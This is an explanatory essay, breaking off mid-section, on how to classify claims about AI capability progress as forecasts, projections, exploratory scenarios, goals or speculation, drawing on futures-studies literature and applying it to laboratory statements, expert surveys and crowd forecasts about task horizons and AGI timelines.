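# Classifying claims about AI capability progress as forecasts, scenarios or speculation

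## What forecasts, scenarios and speculation are

Claims about AI capability progress are statements about what AI models will, could or might be able to do at a later date. AI laboratories, governments, academic researchers, professional forecasters and critics of the industry all make them. Some claims include a date and a probability, others are stories about how the next few years could go, and many are guesses. Scholars in futures studies, the academic study of how people think about the future, have argued for more than half a century over what to call these different kinds of claims. Governments apply the field's methods in policy foresight, which uses most of the same vocabulary.

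The differences are easiest to see when the claims are about the same subject. The examples that follow are about the length of software tasks that an AI model can complete, and their figures are only illustrative.

A forecast is a claim that a stated outcome will occur by a stated time, with a probability or range, based on evidence that others can check. For example, a forecaster might write that there is a 60% chance that, by the end of 2029, a publicly available model will succeed half the time on programming tasks that take a skilled engineer 160 hours. She would publish the past measurements and the fitted curve she used to get that number.

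An exploratory scenario is a coherent account of one of several possible futures, offered without the claim that it is the most likely. For example, a government foresight team might describe a future in which chip supply tightens in 2027, laboratories use their computing power to make existing models cheaper, the length of tasks AI can complete stalls at about a working week, and software firms reorganise around short jobs that engineers check. The team publishes this alongside three different accounts and does not call it the most likely.

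Speculation is a claim about the future with at least one essential step that no measured trend, tested model or other evidence supports. One example is an essayist's claim that models able to handle month-long tasks will go on to invent a new way of learning, after which task length will no longer be a limit. The claim depends on that invention, and there is no evidence about whether it will happen. Classifying a claim as speculation or a forecast does not settle whether it will come true.

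### Benchmarks, time horizons and doubling times

Most of these claims concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Researchers compare models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark score is usually a percentage of tasks solved, and once the best models solve nearly all of them the benchmark no longer separates one from another. The time horizon gets round part of this problem by expressing difficulty in hours. Researchers time skilled people on a range of tasks, run the model on the same tasks, and fit a curve to the model's success rate as the tasks get longer for people. The task length at which the curve passes 50% is the model's 50% time horizon. Its 80% horizon is shorter, because the model has to succeed more often. Neither figure is the time the model spends working: it may finish an eight-hour task in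 minutes. (Foresight practitioners use the same phrase for something else, the date at which a study sets its visions or projections, typically 5 to 50 years away according to Eionet's *Foresight Dictionary*, a glossary from the European environment information network.)

Doubling time is the time in which a quantity that grows exponentially becomes twice as large. If a horizon of H₀ hours doubles every D months, then after t months it is

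H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/D).

With a doubling time of six months, 10 hours becomes 160 hours after two years, or four doublings. With a doubling time of eight months it becomes 80 hours, and with four months, 640. A twofold disagreement about the doubling time therefore leads to an eightfold disagreement about the result after two years, and the gap widens every year after that.

### Possible, probable and preferable futures

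Roy Amara, a former president of the Institute for the Future, divided the subject of futures studies into possible, probable and preferable futures. He also proposed three premises for the field, which Voros (2001), in *A primer on Futures Studies, foresight and the use of scenarios*, half-jokingly restates as laws: the future is not predetermined, it is not predictable, and present choices influence it. Voros argues for the second premise on the grounds that nobody could collect information precise enough to calculate the one future that will arrive. Taken literally, the premise would exclude all forecasts, but this argument only rules out certainty, so it still allows forecasts that give a probability, such as a 60% chance.

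Voros sorts futures into four classes, adapted from a different scheme. Possible futures include anything people can imagine, even if it needs knowledge that nobody has yet (his example is the warp drive in *Star Trek*). Plausible futures fit current knowledge of how things work. Probable futures are the likely ones, and stem partly from the continuation of present trends. Preferable futures are the ones somebody wants, and they can fall in any of the other classes. In 1961 the Moon landing was President Kennedy's preferred future but, on Voros's account, only a possible one. It became plausible and then probable as people produced the missing knowledge during the decade. A classification therefore needs a date, because an AI claim that was speculation two years ago may now have evidence behind it, even if its wording is the same.

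Börjeson and colleagues (2006), in *Scenario types and techniques*, rebuilt Amara's division around what the user of a study wants to know. In predictive studies researchers ask what will happen, in explorative studies what can happen, and in normative studies how someone can reach a specific target. Goeminne and Mutombo, in *The field of scenarios*, match the three questions to probable, possible and preferable futures. Each category holds two types, which FoAM's *scenario methods*, a wiki page on the subject, lists by name:

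| Question | Category | Types | An AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| What will happen? | Predictive | Forecasts; what-if | A probability that models reach a given time horizon by 2029 |
| What can happen? | Explorative | External; strategic | Several accounts of AI progress under different chip supplies |
| How can a target be reached? | Normative | Preserving; transforming | A laboratory's plan to build an automated researcher by a set date |

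The normative row is at the bottom of the table, but it is important for AI because laboratories often announce goals that journalists report as predictions. A goal is what someone intends or wants to bring about, which may differ from what they expect. An executive can set a goal for 2028 and privately think there is a one-in-five chance of meeting it.

Researchers define these categories differently. In *An updated scenario typology* (2003), Van Notten, Rotmans and colleagues examined about 70 scenario studies and assumed that there is no "correct" definition of a scenario. They class studies of probable futures as normative, along with studies of preferable ones, whereas Börjeson and colleagues class studies of the most likely outcome as predictive. Börjeson and colleagues also count forecasts as scenarios because many practitioners do, but they acknowledge that Herman Kahn and Anthony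 Wiener, who helped found the scenario method in the 1960s, would not have done so. Kahn and Wiener defined a scenario as a hypothetical sequence of events that an analyst constructs to draw attention to causes and decision points.

The narrow use of "scenario", which excludes predictions, is better for classifying claims about AI. Readers mainly need to know whether the author is predicting the outcome, and the broad use obscures this. For example, Eionet's glossary defines a "reference scenario" as the future that a study's developers believe, openly or tacitly, will occur, which is a prediction despite its name. Governments' published sets of AI scenarios, such as those from the OECD and the UK, also need to be checked for predictions.

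### Projections

A projection states what follows if a named assumption holds, without asserting that it will hold. "If the time horizon keeps doubling every six months, a ten-hour horizon will reach 160 hours in two years" is a projection, and its arithmetic is correct. It has a number and a date, like a forecast, but like a scenario it doesn't commit its author to any claim about the real world. According to Eionet, a projection becomes a prediction once someone calls it the most likely course. Adding "we expect this to continue" to a chart's caption can therefore turn a projection into a prediction without any change to the chart itself.

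A projection usually works out the consequences of one assumption in one model, while an exploratory scenario has to make several developments consistent with one another. If the scenario includes a chip shortage, for example, the shortage has to affect prices, and prices have to affect what laboratories train. Forecasters also put probabilities on trends breaking, so not every forecast should count as a projection with confidence added. Eionet describes forecasting as the prediction of a surprise-free future, which fits trend extrapolation, the continuing of a pattern fitted to past measurements, but is too narrow for AI.

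Goeminne and Mutombo attribute the distrust of *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 report built on a computer model called World3, largely to a misunderstanding of what such information was for. The model runs showed where the world was heading if nothing profound changed. People who mistake an AI projection for a forecast risk the same disappointment. They may plan around 160 hours and, when the trend changes, conclude that the people who made the projection were charlatans.

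The opposite error is to classify a supported forecast as speculation because nobody can know the future. Suppose good evidence supports a 30% chance that models will take over most of a profession's routine work within three years. An official who dismisses this as guesswork misses a warning, since a 30% chance of that much disruption is usually reason enough to prepare. The objection that nobody can know applies equally to every claim about the future, so it is no help in separating careful claims from careless ones.

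### Conjecture and evidence

Bertrand de Jouvenel, the French thinker who founded the Futuribles project, argued in *Futuribles* (1965) that there cannot be a science of the future, but there are rigorous ways of thinking about it. He called the product of such thinking conjecture, which *Quality Criteria for Scientific Futures Research* (Kuusi, Cuhls and Steinmüller, 2015) describes as "justified speculation about the future". "Speculation" is a neutral term in that phrase, and Kahn and Wiener used it in the subtitle of their book on the year 2000. In current arguments about AI it is mostly an insult, which is a reason to give it a definition that people can check.

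The key word in de Jouvenel's phrase is "justified", and Kuusi and colleagues explain what it could mean here. Nobody can verify a statement about 2030 before 2030, so the best available knowledge of the future is well-argued belief. They call a future possible only if a causal chain or storyline connects it to present evidence, which may be as slight as a weak signal, an early and uncertain sign of change. They call a future with no such connection an "abstract possibility". They also do not count work as futures research if it collects facts pointing towards one future and leaves out similar facts pointing towards others. A chart showing only the benchmarks on which models improved quickly would fail that standard.

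Under the definition above, a claim is speculative if any step its conclusion depends on has no supporting evidence. A conjecture with evidence for every essential step is a supported forecast, projection or scenario. This threshold is deliberately low. Weak, contested or indirect evidence still counts, but any weakness should be reported alongside the label.

Whether a claim comes true does not determine its category. A forecast that gives an event an 80% probability is still a forecast if the event does not happen, and an essayist's guess is still speculation if it turns out to be right. Bishop (1998), in *Book Review*, summarises the view of Wendell Bell, a sociologist who wrote a standard work on the foundations of futures studies. In Bell's view, a belief can be reasonable even if nobody can show it to be true, and people were not necessarily wrong to hold it if it turns out to be false.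 Forecasts made to support practical decisions still need to be rigorous. Amara and Salancik, in *Forecasting*, say that futures forecasting differs from scientific prediction in purpose, not rigour, because scientists want to test a model and futures researchers want one good enough to support a choice.

### Form against evidence

Forecasts and scenarios differ in what the author asserts, whereas calling a claim speculation is a judgment about how well it is supported, so the three terms do not lie on one scale. Older definitions often combine what is asserted with how well it is supported. *Futures Studies as Human and Social Activity*, an encyclopedia article, quotes Jantsch's 1967 definition of forecasting as "a probabilistic statement, on a relatively high level of confidence" about the future. The probability is part of what the author asserts, but the confidence should depend on the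 evidence, and a writer can state a probability without having any evidence for it.

Suppose a commentator says there is a 75% chance that by June 2029 an AI model will complete software projects that take a skilled engineer a year. When asked for the basis, he can't offer a trend, a forecasting model, a record of past forecasts or an argument. His claim has the form of a forecast, because it gives a date, an outcome and a probability that people can score later, but it is also speculation, because he has nothing to support it. Calling it only a forecast would overstate its support, and calling it only speculation would hide the fact that, unlike most speculation, it can turn out plainly wrong.

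Two separate judgements give a grid:

| What the author asserts | Every essential step has some evidence | At least one essential step has none |
|---|---|---|
| This will happen by a stated time, with this probability or range | Forecast | Forecast in form, speculation in evidence |
| This follows if a named assumption holds | Projection | Projection in form, speculation in evidence |
| This is one of several things that could happen | Supported exploratory scenario | Scenario in form, speculation in evidence |
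| We intend to bring this about | Goal with a supported route | Goal with a speculative route |

Each type of claim needs different evidence. A forecast needs evidence that the outcome will occur with roughly the stated probability. A projection needs support for the step from its assumption to the result, but not for the assumption itself. A scenario needs enough evidence to show that each event could lead to the next, even if the whole sequence is unlikely. For a goal, intention and feasibility need separate evidence. A signed budget, for example, is good evidence that a laboratory means to build something but poor evidence that it will succeed.

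Many claims fit the top row badly. The essayist who wrote about the new way of learning said it "will" happen but gave no date or probability. Claims like that are incomplete forecasts, and recording what is missing is more honest than filling it in for the author.

### The order of work

Because form and evidence are separate judgements, they go in separate steps, and form comes first: nobody can say whether the evidence is sufficient before knowing what it has to support. Before either comes the job of splitting a document into single claims, since Börjeson and colleagues observe that one study can contain several types at once. A laboratory's essay may hold a measured trend, a projection, a goal and a guess on the same page. The full sequence is:

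1. Separate the claims in the text and write down what the author asserts in each.
2. Find the evidential basis, meaning the data, models, judgements and arguments on which the claim rests.
3. Apply the tests that suit the form. For a forecast built on a trend, that means asking whether the trend can bear the extrapolation. For a scenario, it means asking whether the account is coherent and really one of several.
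4. Look for an essential step with nothing behind it.
5. Where experts dispute the trend itself, find out whether they disagree about a number or face deep uncertainty, in which the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model or the probabilities.
6. Record the label with its reasons and its date, and revise it when the evidence changes.

There seems to be no published procedure for applying these three labels to claims about AI, although one may exist, since futures studies is a scattered field. Several parts of the procedure used here come from published work. Börjeson and colleagues ask what the author asserts, and they treat a consistency check as an ordinary part of building scenarios. Eionet provides the rule for when a projection becomes a prediction, and Kuusi and colleagues require a chain back to present evidence. The grid, the rule that a single unsupported essential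 step makes a claim speculative, and the six-step order combine this material in a new way. Nobody has tested whether two readers using them would give the same text the same labels.

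## Separating the claims in a text and stating what each one says

A whole report is usually too large for a single label. In its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reports that the length of task AI models can complete has been doubling roughly every four months, and works out what follows if that continues. It also expects Claude's code to be better than its engineers' code within the year, describes three possible futures, and promises to organise discussions about the questions they raise. Labelling the whole essay a forecast would misdescribe most of these statements, as would labelling it speculation.

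### The claim record

The classifier copies out every sentence about the future word for word, including those in chart captions and footnotes, and classifies each one separately. Sentences about the past get no label, but they are worth keeping because they are often the evidence for the claims about the future.

For each sentence, the reader records:

- the outcome, in enough detail that someone could later check whether it happened
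- the date or period
- the probability or range
- any condition the claim depends on
- the speaker, and when they spoke

Anthropic's claim about week-long tasks gives this record:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Wording | "In 2027, AI systems could be capable of tasks that take a person weeks." |
| Outcome | A model completes tasks that take a skilled person weeks, at a 50% success rate |
| Date | During 2027 |
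| Probability | None stated |
| Condition | Task length keeps doubling at the recent rate |
| Speaker | Anthropic (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark), June 2026 |

Two of these entries come from outside the quoted sentence. The condition is in the sentence before it, which begins "If this trend holds" and is about tasks that take days. The success rate is in a footnote. In the main text Anthropic writes about tasks that models can "reliably complete", which sounds like finishing nearly every time, but according to the footnote the main measure from METR, the research organisation behind the time-horizon figures, is for 50% reliability. (Anthropic adds that the trend looks the same at 80%.)

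The probability field stays empty because Anthropic gave no number. A reader who adds one is no longer classifying Anthropic's claim.

The speaker field needs a date because phrases like "this year" depend on it. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, wrote that by the end of the year it expected AI to do tasks roughly one day long with a 50% success rate. Without the publication date, a reader can't tell which year that means. When the length of tasks AI can do doubles every few months, a prediction that was bold one year may already have been met by the next. The 50% is easy to put in the wrong field. It is the share of tasks the model completes, and the sentence includes no probability that Epoch AI's expectation will come true.

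A text can also include claims made by someone other than its publisher. Anthropic's essay includes remarks from its employees, with a note that these are individual views and not company positions. A newspaper that reports a laboratory's target is not making its own prediction.

### What "will", "could", "if" and "we aim to" mean

People use "will" for both intentions and predictions. Anthropic writes that its institute "will conduct research" on how laboratories could verify a slowdown, which is a promise. It also writes that "humans will stop writing code entirely" once AI code is as good as human code, which is a prediction. The difference is whether the speaker can bring the outcome about by deciding to. The prediction is conditional, but Anthropic says elsewhere in the essay that AI and human code are already roughly at parity. Since Anthropic believes the condition is nearly met, the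 claim is close to an unconditional prediction.

"If the trend holds" marks a projection, and the reader can check whether the result follows from the assumption. Anthropic puts Claude Opus 4.6's task horizon at 12 hours in about March 2026. December 2027 is 21 months later, so if the horizon doubles every four months it would reach 12 × 2^(21/4), or about 457 hours, which is more than eleven 40-hour weeks. With the older doubling time of seven months, which Anthropic also mentions, it would reach 12 × 2^(21/7) = 96 hours, still more than two weeks. The claim is therefore modest if the trend holds, and nearly all the doubt is about whether task length will keep growing exponentially. Epoch AI's "we expect" has no such condition, so it is a forecast without a stated probability and, unlike Anthropic's projection, is wrong if the trend breaks.

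"Could" is the least informative of these words, because a writer can use it for an event with a 1% chance or a 95% chance. Anthropic uses it in the sentence about week-long tasks. Several pages later, it describes three possible futures and says it includes the first, in which the trend stalls, "for completeness" and doesn't believe it is likely. This implies that Anthropic considers week-long tasks fairly likely, though it never states a probability.

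It is hard to say how likely Anthropic thinks the trend is to continue, because a trend can slow considerably without stalling, and the later passage covers many measures of capability, not only task length. The safest course is to keep two linked records, one for the projection about week-long tasks and one for the incomplete forecast, with no date or number, that progress is unlikely to stall. Under Eionet's rule, a projection becomes a prediction once someone calls it the most likely course, so the two together come close to a prediction. Quoting only the projection makes Anthropic sound more cautious than it is, but writing that Anthropic predicts week-long tasks in 2027 leaves out the condition that the trend continues.

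"We aim to" marks a goal. Goals worded as expectations are harder to spot. Anthropic says "we expect that we would slow down" if other leading developers verifiably did so too. Since Anthropic itself would decide whether to slow down, this is a conditional statement of intent.

### The outcome and the stage it belongs to

Two claims with different dates can look contradictory when they are about different events. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, separate three stages. In the first, some system has the capability, probably inside the company that built it. In the second, deployment, the capability is part of widely used products or workflows. The third begins when the capability measurably affects productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states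 on a significant scale.

Their example is a researcher who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that matches people across most kinds of work. Both predictions can be right, because the researcher is talking about the first stage and the economist about the third. Anthropic's claim about week-long tasks belongs to the first stage and doesn't by itself imply anything about how many firms will hand such tasks over.

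The number of years between stages is not fixed. Sarma and colleagues warn decision-makers not to assume that the historical gaps will hold for AI. They cite research on American factories, where productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after manufacturers first adopted electricity. ChatGPT, by contrast, reached 100 million users within two months.

The stage doesn't establish what the outcome is, though, and a record that only says "AGI" has no usable outcome because definitions of the term differ. Sarma and colleagues collect definitions of AGI and related terms. One requires AI to do most economically valuable work at human level. Another gives a percentage score based on ten cognitive domains, on which GPT-4 gets 27% and GPT-5 gets 57%. "Transformative AI" means AI that changes society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In policy exercises in 2024,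 participants' recommendations varied dramatically with the definition of AGI they had in mind and how much time they thought they had.

#### A 69-year gap between two definitions

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers from autumn 2023. Some respondents forecast high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others forecast the full automation of labour, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation of labour by 2116.

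Each of these years is the one in which an average of respondents' probability curves passed 50%. Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, then averaged the curves. People often call the resulting years medians, but neither is the middle answer in a list of respondents' dates.

RAND's stages might seem to explain the gap, and Sarma and colleagues do say that full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as capability. But the survey's definition excludes deployment. For both questions, Grace and colleagues told respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption." If an occupation is a bundle of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and the two years should be close together. Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and say they don't know its cause. They offer several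 possibilities:

- Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption.
- The other group first had to think about particular jobs, including truck driver and surgeon, and this may have made full automation seem further away.
- Some may have thought of physical work only when asked about occupations, or taken the question to be about adoption despite the instruction.

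*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of 352 researchers, had already found this gap. Respondents expected full automation much later than HLMI, with a 50% chance only after 122 years.

The form of the question made a difference even when the definition stayed the same. Grace and colleagues gave half of their respondents fixed years and asked for probabilities, and gave the other half fixed probabilities and asked for years. The first group's forecast put a 50% chance of HLMI 34 years away and the second group's put it 17 years away. Nobody knows which form is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues weighted them equally. The headline year of 2047 is partly a result of that choice. (How far expert surveys deserve trust is a separate question about evidence.)

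Copying a definition from the original survey is therefore safer than copying it from someone else's summary. Sarma and colleagues describe HLMI as the ability to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". That wording comes from an older survey, and it is a much easier standard to meet than doing every task better and more cheaply. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey, uses the initials HLMI in a third way, for machines that outperform the median paid human at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks.

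Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the year for HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047 and the year for full automation moved from 2164 to 2116. Because the dates shifted that far in one year, we can't infer from them what researchers think in late 2026.

### Goals and predictions

A goal and a forecast can have the same outcome and the same date. Minkkinen, Auffermann and Ahokas (2019), in *Six foresight frames*, give a useful way to keep them apart. They sort foresight work by how unpredictable the people doing it take the future to be, and by how much they are trying to change it:

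| Perceived unpredictability | Little pursued change | More pursued change |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Predictive: estimate the probabilities of outcomes | Planning: work out the steps to a desired outcome |
| Medium | Scenaric: develop alternatives without probabilities | Visionary: set a high-level goal although the path is uncertain |
| High | Critical: question present assumptions about the future | Transformative: open up new paths without defining an end point |

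Forecasts belong in the top left cell and exploratory scenarios in the one below it. Goals belong in the right-hand column, since a developer that misses a goal has failed to do something, not misjudged a probability. Minkkinen and colleagues built the typology for whole foresight processes, starting with Finnish security planning, and describe the frames as ideal types that many real cases won't fit neatly. Applying the frames to single sentences stretches them, but the right-hand column still helps readers remember that some statements about the future are not attempts to predict it.

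OpenAI made the best-known statement of this sort in October 2025, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, presented targets of an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* uses the verbs "plans" and "aims". MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* quotes Altman as adding, "We may totally fail at this goal". The 2026 milestone makes the 2028 target resemble planning, while Altman's admission is closer to the visionary frame, but neither makes the target a forecast.

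Some press coverage presented OpenAI's targets as predictions. A writer for The Information called them a "very specific prediction". The OECD's *OpenAI Plans Autonomous AI Researcher by 2028* (2025), an entry in its AI incident monitor, lists a NewsBytes headline with the claim that OpenAI "shall have" an autonomous AI researcher by 2028.

Descriptions of the outcome have also varied. The Decoder described a fully autonomous researcher that could run independent projects. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes the aim as an automated researcher "that can work under human supervision". A record of the goal should use OpenAI's latest wording and note the earlier versions, because someone will have to decide in March 2028 whether OpenAI met it.

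In June 2026 OpenAI also wrote of an "internal belief" that by March 2028, the same month as its goal, AI systems "may" be doing a significant fraction of its research alongside its own staff. This claim needs its own record because the outcome is weaker than an automated researcher and "may" doesn't specify a probability. It is closer to a prediction than the goal is, and a better guide to what OpenAI expects.

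### When a goal is evidence about what will happen

An announced goal is evidence that the outcome will occur only if developers who will succeed announce such goals more often than developers who will fail. Suppose, for illustration, that a reader gives OpenAI a 20% chance of having its automated researcher by March 2028. She thinks a developer that will meet the target would announce it 90% of the time, and a developer that will miss it would announce it 60% of the time. The announcement multiplies the odds by 90/60, from 1:4 to 3:8, which raises the probability to about 27%. If both developers were equally likely to announce the target, the probability would stay at 20%. This possibility is a real concern, because an ambitious target helps attract investors and staff whether or not the developer can meet it.

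Committing money to a goal makes it more credible. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had committed about $1.4 trillion to infrastructure, roughly 30 gigawatts of computing capacity. But a budget is better evidence of intention than of success, and OpenAI can use the same data centres to serve customers if the research goal fails.

A record of meeting earlier targets is better evidence, and OpenAI has begun to build one. In September 2026 it announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached the intern goal on time, and Fortune (2026) reported this with the same qualification. OpenAI uses "intern" to mean a system that can finish clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Over the previous six months, according to OpenAI's figures, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour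 tasks that its agents completed successfully. A later OpenAI report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimates that the agents' success rate without help on tasks of that length rose from 13% in March to 35% in October.

These figures are consistent with the claim to have met the intern goal, because the definition allows for human direction. But they limit how strongly that success supports the 2028 goal. OpenAI set the target, defined it and judged whether it had been met, and people there still choose the research priorities and judge the results. According to Fortune, the 2028 system would be able to set its own research questions, so meeting the intern goal is only weak evidence that AI will be able to take over the work people still do.

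A developer can also miss a goal by choice. OpenAI says it will slow or stop development if it can't make its systems safe enough, and in summer 2026 it paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks after a security incident. Anyone who turns the goal into a forecast has to allow for such pauses as well as technical failure.

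## Identifying the evidence behind a claim

The evidence for a claim is often several documents away from where a reader finds it. For example, a newspaper may cite a review that cites a blog post, whose author ran somebody else's model with new figures. Any writer in the chain can drop a condition or change a definition. The reader therefore follows the references back until she reaches something that isn't a citation, such as a dataset, a model, a set of survey answers, an argument or somebody's unexplained opinion. If she can't trace the claim that far, the claim record should read "no basis found" rather than "no basis exists".

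RAND's 2026 review is a good place to start a search because Sarma and colleagues cover most forecasting methods in a few pages and give references. But large language models did the primary drafting, with human researchers directing, checking and revising, so its figures need checking at their sources. For example, Sarma and colleagues write that, with updated data, compute-based models give central estimates around 2030 for when computers will be powerful enough for AGI. The only reference they give for this is a Substack post. Judging by its title, the post is about Tom Davidson's model of how fast AI improves once it contributes to AI research, but the passage up to that point is about Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors model. Sarma and colleagues also report Cotra's result as a date for AGI, although their chapter on definitions lists her work under transformative AI.

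### Types of prediction and the methods behind them

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, sort AI predictions twice, once by type and once by the method that produced them. They have four types:

- Timeline and outcome predictions put a date on a milestone, such as an AI passing the Turing test by 2000.
- Scenarios are conditional: if someone builds a human-level AI that is cheap to run and easy to copy, mass unemployment will follow.
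- Plans are claims that a certain route would work, for instance scanning a human brain and simulating the scan.
- Issues and metastatements are claims about the whole field, including claims that AI is impossible.

These types describe what a claim asserts, so they are part of judging its form. The "scenario" type is closer to a projection than to an exploratory scenario, because it states what follows from a condition. The "plan" type covers whether a goal is feasible but not whether anyone intends to pursue it.

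The six methods are about evidence. They need some adapting for current claims, since the scheme has no separate place for surveys or forecasting platforms:

| Kind of evidence | Method in the 2014 scheme | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Measured trend | Non-causal model | What did people measure, and is the claim about the same thing? |
| Causal or compute-based model | Causal model | Which inputs did someone measure, and which one changes the result most? |
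| Expert survey | Expert judgement | Who answered, and what was the exact question? |
| Aggregated crowd forecast | None | What rule decides the question, and how soon? |
| Historical analogy | Outside view | Why do these cases belong together? |
| Theoretical argument | Philosophical argument | What would we observe if the argument were wrong? |
| Bare authority | Expert or non-expert judgement | Would the claim convince anyone if a stranger had made it? |

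One prediction can rest on several kinds of evidence. Ray Kurzweil, the American futurist, treats biological evolution, technology and computing as one accelerating process, and builds a causal model on it to predict when the "Singularity" will occur. Moore's law, the steady exponential growth in the number of transistors on a chip, is a key input. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the whole argument rests mainly on Kurzweil's own expertise.

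### Trends and models

A measured trend is good evidence about the quantity measured. In the 1995 edition of their AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997. Most other attempts to forecast AI went badly. *Forecasting AI Progress* tentatively attributes the difference to chess having a widely accepted measure of performance, which general machine intelligence lacks. Similarly, a trend in the length of software tasks supports a claim about longer software tasks. A claim about AGI also needs evidence connecting task length to general ability, which the trend doesn't provide.

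Trends in AI benchmark scores often exaggerate progress. Test questions leak into training data, and developers tune their models to a benchmark once it becomes a target, so scores can rise faster than the ability they are supposed to measure. Errors also grow the further a trend is extrapolated.

A causal model calculates an outcome from its causes. Its main advantage is that the modeller has to state her assumptions, so other people can change them. In Davidson's model, only a few years may separate AI that slightly speeds up research from AI that can replace researchers completely. This result depends heavily on how easily AI can substitute for human researchers, which is very uncertain. The model is therefore better evidence for a projection ("if AI substitutes this easily, the transition takes this long") than for a date.

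Modellers can also leave out a step in their argument. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, criticise what they call "Moore's law hence AI" arguments, in which AI arrives once computers match some property of the brain. They distinguish problems that enough work and money will solve (grind) from problems that need a new idea (insight). The argument works only if building AI is all grind, which its proponents often don't show.

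### Surveys and crowd forecasts

An expert survey is direct evidence of what experts believe but only indirect evidence of what AI will do. Its results can also depend heavily on which experts are surveyed. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018 and received 164 complete responses. The median forecast gave a 50% chance that AI could do 99% of paid human tasks within 50 years. But which conference respondents attended had a statistically significant effect on all the forecasts, and respondents from a meeting on human-level AI gave earlier dates with less uncertainty. We would expect this if people who think human-level AI is close are more likely to work on it.

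Grace and colleagues looked for a related bias in their 2023 survey and found that most groups responded at similar rates. This reduces the concern about who replied, but it can't show whether researchers who publish at leading AI venues are more optimistic than other well-informed people.

Armstrong and colleagues also use psychological research to give a general reason for doubting expert predictions of human-level AI. Experts do well on repetitive tasks that they can break into parts and on which they get quick feedback, but predicting when human-level AI will arrive is a unique task with almost no feedback. Gruetzemacher and colleagues tried to address this problem by including four questions that would resolve within about three years, such as whether certain kinds of self-driving car would be available, so that they could test how well respondents forecast.

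Crowd forecasts come from platforms such as Metaculus, which combine the predictions of many people. They have a good record on short-term questions with clear rules and react to news much faster than annual surveys. According to Sarma and colleagues, the Metaculus median for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. But a platform has to define AGI by a criterion that someone can check. That criterion is usually easier to meet than what people mean by AGI, so the platform's dates tend to be earlier. On markets with few traders, investors in AI companies could also move the price. Skill on short-term questions may not extend to long-term ones. In a tournament on existential risk, skilled generalist forecasters and subject experts still disagreed substantially about AI after months of structured discussion.

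Sarma and colleagues argue that the shift towards earlier dates is more credible because surveys, crowds and compute-based models all show it independently. This argument probably overstates their independence, because crowd forecasters can read the surveys and trend charts, and the same AI model releases are likely to have influenced everyone. A reader who counts each method as separate confirmation may be counting the same evidence several times.

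### Analogy, argument and authority

A historical analogy can show how developments of a certain kind usually go, if the kind is well chosen. Armstrong and colleagues suggest testing an analogy by imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the pattern would still hold. They try this on the economist Robin Hanson's model, which treats hunting, farming and industry as a series of revolutions and uses it to predict the next one. If Europe had lacked large coal reserves, the industrial revolution might have come later, and the model would give a different date for AI. Moore's law would still hold under most such changes, as long as there was a market economy and no catastrophe. The test shows that Hanson's model assumes the dates of past revolutions were not accidents, though it doesn't refute the model.

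Theoretical arguments can rule things out or identify a mechanism, but they often establish less than they seem to. For example, Bruce Edmonds showed that no intelligence can outperform all others in every circumstance. Armstrong and colleagues point out that this is compatible with an algorithm that beats every human in every situation a human will ever meet. The result therefore doesn't prove that general AI is impossible, although it sounds as if it does. It is also hard to derive a date from such an argument without adding a trend or a guess.

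A claim rests on bare authority when the speaker's standing is its only support. The best-known failure of such a claim is the prediction in the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave artificial intelligence its name. John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon thought that ten people could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language and improve themselves. Armstrong and colleagues consider this the most reliable estimate available at the time, but it was far too optimistic. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in AI, was much more accurate in 1965 when he warned that early successes would lead to inflated claims and then disappointment.

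These cases show that even excellent credentials are weak evidence that someone's prediction about a machine nobody has built is right. They don't show that outsiders are generally better, since there are only two of them and both are famous. To reduce the influence of reputation, Armstrong and colleagues suggest imagining that the same prediction came from the Archbishop of Canterbury or the Unabomber.

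### Do experts always say twenty years?

People often claim that experts always put human-level AI 15 to 25 years in the future. Sarma and colleagues repeat this claim, calling it "moving horizon" bias, but warn that the dataset is limited. Their reference leads back to the 2012 study by Armstrong and Sotala.

For that study, Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI) searched the literature and collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong converted each of these dates to a single year. He took the middle of a range, the year given a 50% chance, or the median expert's answer, and used his own judgement for phrases like "within thirty years".

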